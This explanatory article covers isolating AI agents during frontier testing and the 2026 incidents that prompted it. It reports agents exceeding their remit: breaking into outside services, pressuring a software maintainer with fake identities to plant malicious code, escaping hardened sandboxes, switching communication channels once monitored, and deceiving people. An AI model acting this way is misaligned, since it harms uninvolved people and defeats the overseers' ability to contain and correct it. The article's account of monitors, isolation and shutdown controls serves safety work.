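A model can read a saved web page but cannot place an order on it. For tasks that change something, developers can write a program that imitates the service, such as a shop or mail system, and reset it after each run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses simulated networks called cyber ranges to measure how well models can attack computers.

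These substitutes make it practical to refuse all outside traffic, but a sandbox still has to block that traffic, including name lookups.

### What an offline test can measure

Offline tests work well for tasks that depend on fixed material and less well for tasks that depend on a changing world or on other people.

| Ability | How well an offline test measures it |
|---|---|
| Finding and combining information | Well, if the collection is large enough to make the search realistic |
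| Writing and testing software | Well, if the necessary packages are in the store |
| Attacking or defending a network | Fairly well, but only on the systems the designers included |
| Using current news or prices | Poorly, because the stored pages grow old |
| Operating real websites | Poorly, because real sites change, fail and turn away automated visitors |
| Dealing with people | Only with simulated people, who may be easier or harder to persuade |

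A stored web also has advantages for testing. Every model gets the same pages, which makes results easier to compare. The developer can leave out published solutions, which an agent on the live web may find instead of working out the answer. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, though leaving out solutions would prevent only one kind of cheating.

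A harder problem is that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation. In April, AISI described an agent in one of its sandboxes that had identified the institute by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A stored copy of the web may provide further clues, because its news stops on a particular day.

Simulations can reveal dangerous tendencies. AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people use. The rate might differ on the live internet, but measuring it there would put real projects at risk, so simulations are better for this kind of test.

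### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face during internal runs. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI later put the number of compromised services at four. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and, according to 程, found three incidents in which its model Claude had entered other organisations' systems. In the same month, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into a real website during a test, read information there and changed a database.

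In September, OpenAI's monitors detected that a research model had gained limited internet access. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

On 18 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards, according to an EconoTimes news summary.

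The AISI case is different because the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that this was meant to let the agents download tools and to make the test reflect what a capable human attacker can do. The institute had also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block misuse of a model's hacking skills.

AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 times in all. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs.

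Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions outside the test, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%).

These percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

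The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on the morning of the 28th, and staff stopped every run and isolated the machines involved within an hour of the alert. However, nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself, so the agents had up to three days before anyone intervened.

### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that AISI had made all three and could resume most of its evaluation work. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, helped with the changes.

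AISI tightened internet access first. Staff must now justify giving agents access instead of treating it as the default. It already had fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and decided to build them into its cyber ranges as well.

The agent tried to plant malicious code on GitHub, so an allowlist that permitted the whole site would not have stopped it. AISI would need either to write narrower rules or to block GitHub altogether and provide a stored copy of the tools. The stored copy seems better when testers know in advance which tools a challenge requires.

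The second change is real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside an evaluation's scope. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, gave similar advice after the incident, warning organisations not to rely only on detecting incidents after they happen.

AISI also now expects its test designers to assume that a capable model may exceed its remit, and to limit in advance what the model could do. Staff check that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. This check is especially useful offline, where a missing page or package can make a task impossible. AISI sees good reason to think that models are more likely to break rules when a task is nearly impossible.

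### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It reviewed the jobs one by one before letting them resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, adds that the company paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold at publication.

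The new rules required stronger sandboxes for model-written code. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and designed its network controls so that a break-in at one job or service would not by itself open a route to the internet.

At the same time, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all tool-using RL training and evaluations of models at least as capable as Sol. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which review the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

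OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. If the alert was for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An agent, which can try many commands a minute, could therefore keep running for up to an hour after the first sign of trouble.

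By November, the response was much faster. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the system automatically pauses a model's work if it reaches the internet. A separate control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. Frontier research models also stop if that control becomes unavailable. By contrast, Claude Code keeps running by default when its sandbox cannot start.

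In September, within weeks of its introduction, OpenAI's new monitoring detected the research model, which had exploited a configuration error. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap. The monitoring worked, but the incident showed that August's stricter controls could still contain a mistake. Training offline reduces the scope for such mistakes because no task needs an exception for the live web.

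OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of comprehensive, evidence-based argument about a system's risks used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and was still working on a framework, so the proposal did not yet give outsiders a fixed standard for judging a decision to resume.

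### The Australian guidance

On 12 November, the Australian government published advice for other organisations that run such tests. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) covers tests of cyber capability in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests with reduced safeguards. It does not cover agents in everyday use. The Directorate, Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, recommends four main actions:

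- Work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. This is called threat modelling.
- Limit permissions, and use short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke.
- Test emergency shutdown procedures, and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test.
- Fix vulnerabilities, and use the lessons of incidents and evaluations to improve later tests.

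Threat modelling would probably have been the most useful of these for AISI. The institute had judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models but, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A tester who listed everything an agent could do with an open connection, beyond downloading tools, would have had to consider that it could message strangers and contribute to public software.

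Short-lived credentials would have helped less, because they limit access that the tester has given the agent, and AISI's agent created its own accounts on an outside service. AISI could not make those accounts expire and had to work with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there. Only restricting the connection could have prevented the agent from creating the accounts.

The guidance also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI had not told its agents to avoid social engineering (deceiving people to gain access) because the instruction had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Adding it takes almost no effort and may prevent some incidents. But testers often study models to find out whether they follow instructions under pressure, so the safety of outsiders should not depend on their doing so.

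### Is isolation or training enough by itself?

The argument for relying on isolation is that it works regardless of what a model intends. It would have been enough in the AISI incident, where no agent tried to break out of its sandbox. The agents used a connection the institute had given them, and without it they could not have contacted anyone.

OpenAI's experience is the main evidence against relying on isolation alone. In July, its agents reached outside systems from an environment meant to block such access, and in September a research model again gained some outside access. EconoTimes concludes that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI's August post is consistent with this, since it describes monitoring, alignment and security measures as safeguards that reinforce one another.

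OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new training environment. The company's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that OpenAI had isolated. According to 程, when OpenAI began monitoring one means of communication, the models found another.

These attacks let OpenAI find weaknesses before a model in training did, but they cannot show that none remain. A barrier that stops today's strongest model may not stop its successor, so the tests have to continue. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI does not claim its environments are impossible to breach.

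Security experts interviewed by Alspach suggest that the most capable models may need to be tested on air-gapped machines, which have no network link to the outside. This would remove the paths to the internet that OpenAI's agents found, though agents on the same machines might still be able to communicate with each other. Air-gapping is practical for a short evaluation on a few computers, but would be harder for a large training cluster, because staff need to load data, install updates and repair faults, often remotely.

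Relying on a model's training instead has even less support. Despite alignment training, Mythos 5 still deceived people when a task was difficult. In most of the cases Anthropic reported in October, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI cited the limits of alignment research as a reason for going offline. AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

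Combining the safeguards helps most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that a barrier fails in one run out of 1,000 and that monitoring misses one breach in 10. If the two failures are unrelated, an undetected breach occurs in one run out of 10,000:

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

These numbers are only an illustration. The real risk could be much higher, because a model skilled enough to defeat the barrier may also be better at hiding from the monitor. Two safeguards that run on the same machine or depend on the same password can also fail together. Good training reduces the risk by making the model less likely to look for a weakness.

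It seems reasonable to run frontier training and tests of hacking ability offline, even though this makes them less realistic. The people whom AISI's agents contacted had not agreed to take part in an experiment. If a question can be answered only on the live internet, a tester can still make the case for a narrow exception, as AISI now requires.

### Why released products keep their internet access

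A model in development may not have completed its safety and alignment training, and testers often remove safeguards to measure its full capabilities. AISI says the model configurations involved in its incident were not commercially available. The results are therefore better evidence of what those models could do than of how an ordinary customer's agent is likely to behave.

Customers also need agents to do things that saved web pages don't allow, such as answering today's mail, checking a current price or reporting the state of a router. This isolation therefore has to end, at least partly, when a model goes into use. From then on, the model's training matters more, as do the product's permissions and network rules.

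OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, employee use and public release. EconoTimes reports that models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. Before employees use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with access to the internet and company systems.

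A model trained offline may do its first extended work on the live web when employees start using it. Their use can reveal problems that did not appear with stored pages, while the company is watching closely and before millions of customers have access. The model's mistakes can still affect people outside the company, so the first employees to use it should give it narrow permissions and widen them gradually.

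Some released products can also work offline for part of a task, as Codex's cloud version does by default after setup. This suits programming jobs whose requirements the user can predict, but an agent that has to look up new documentation partway through needs at least a short allowlist.
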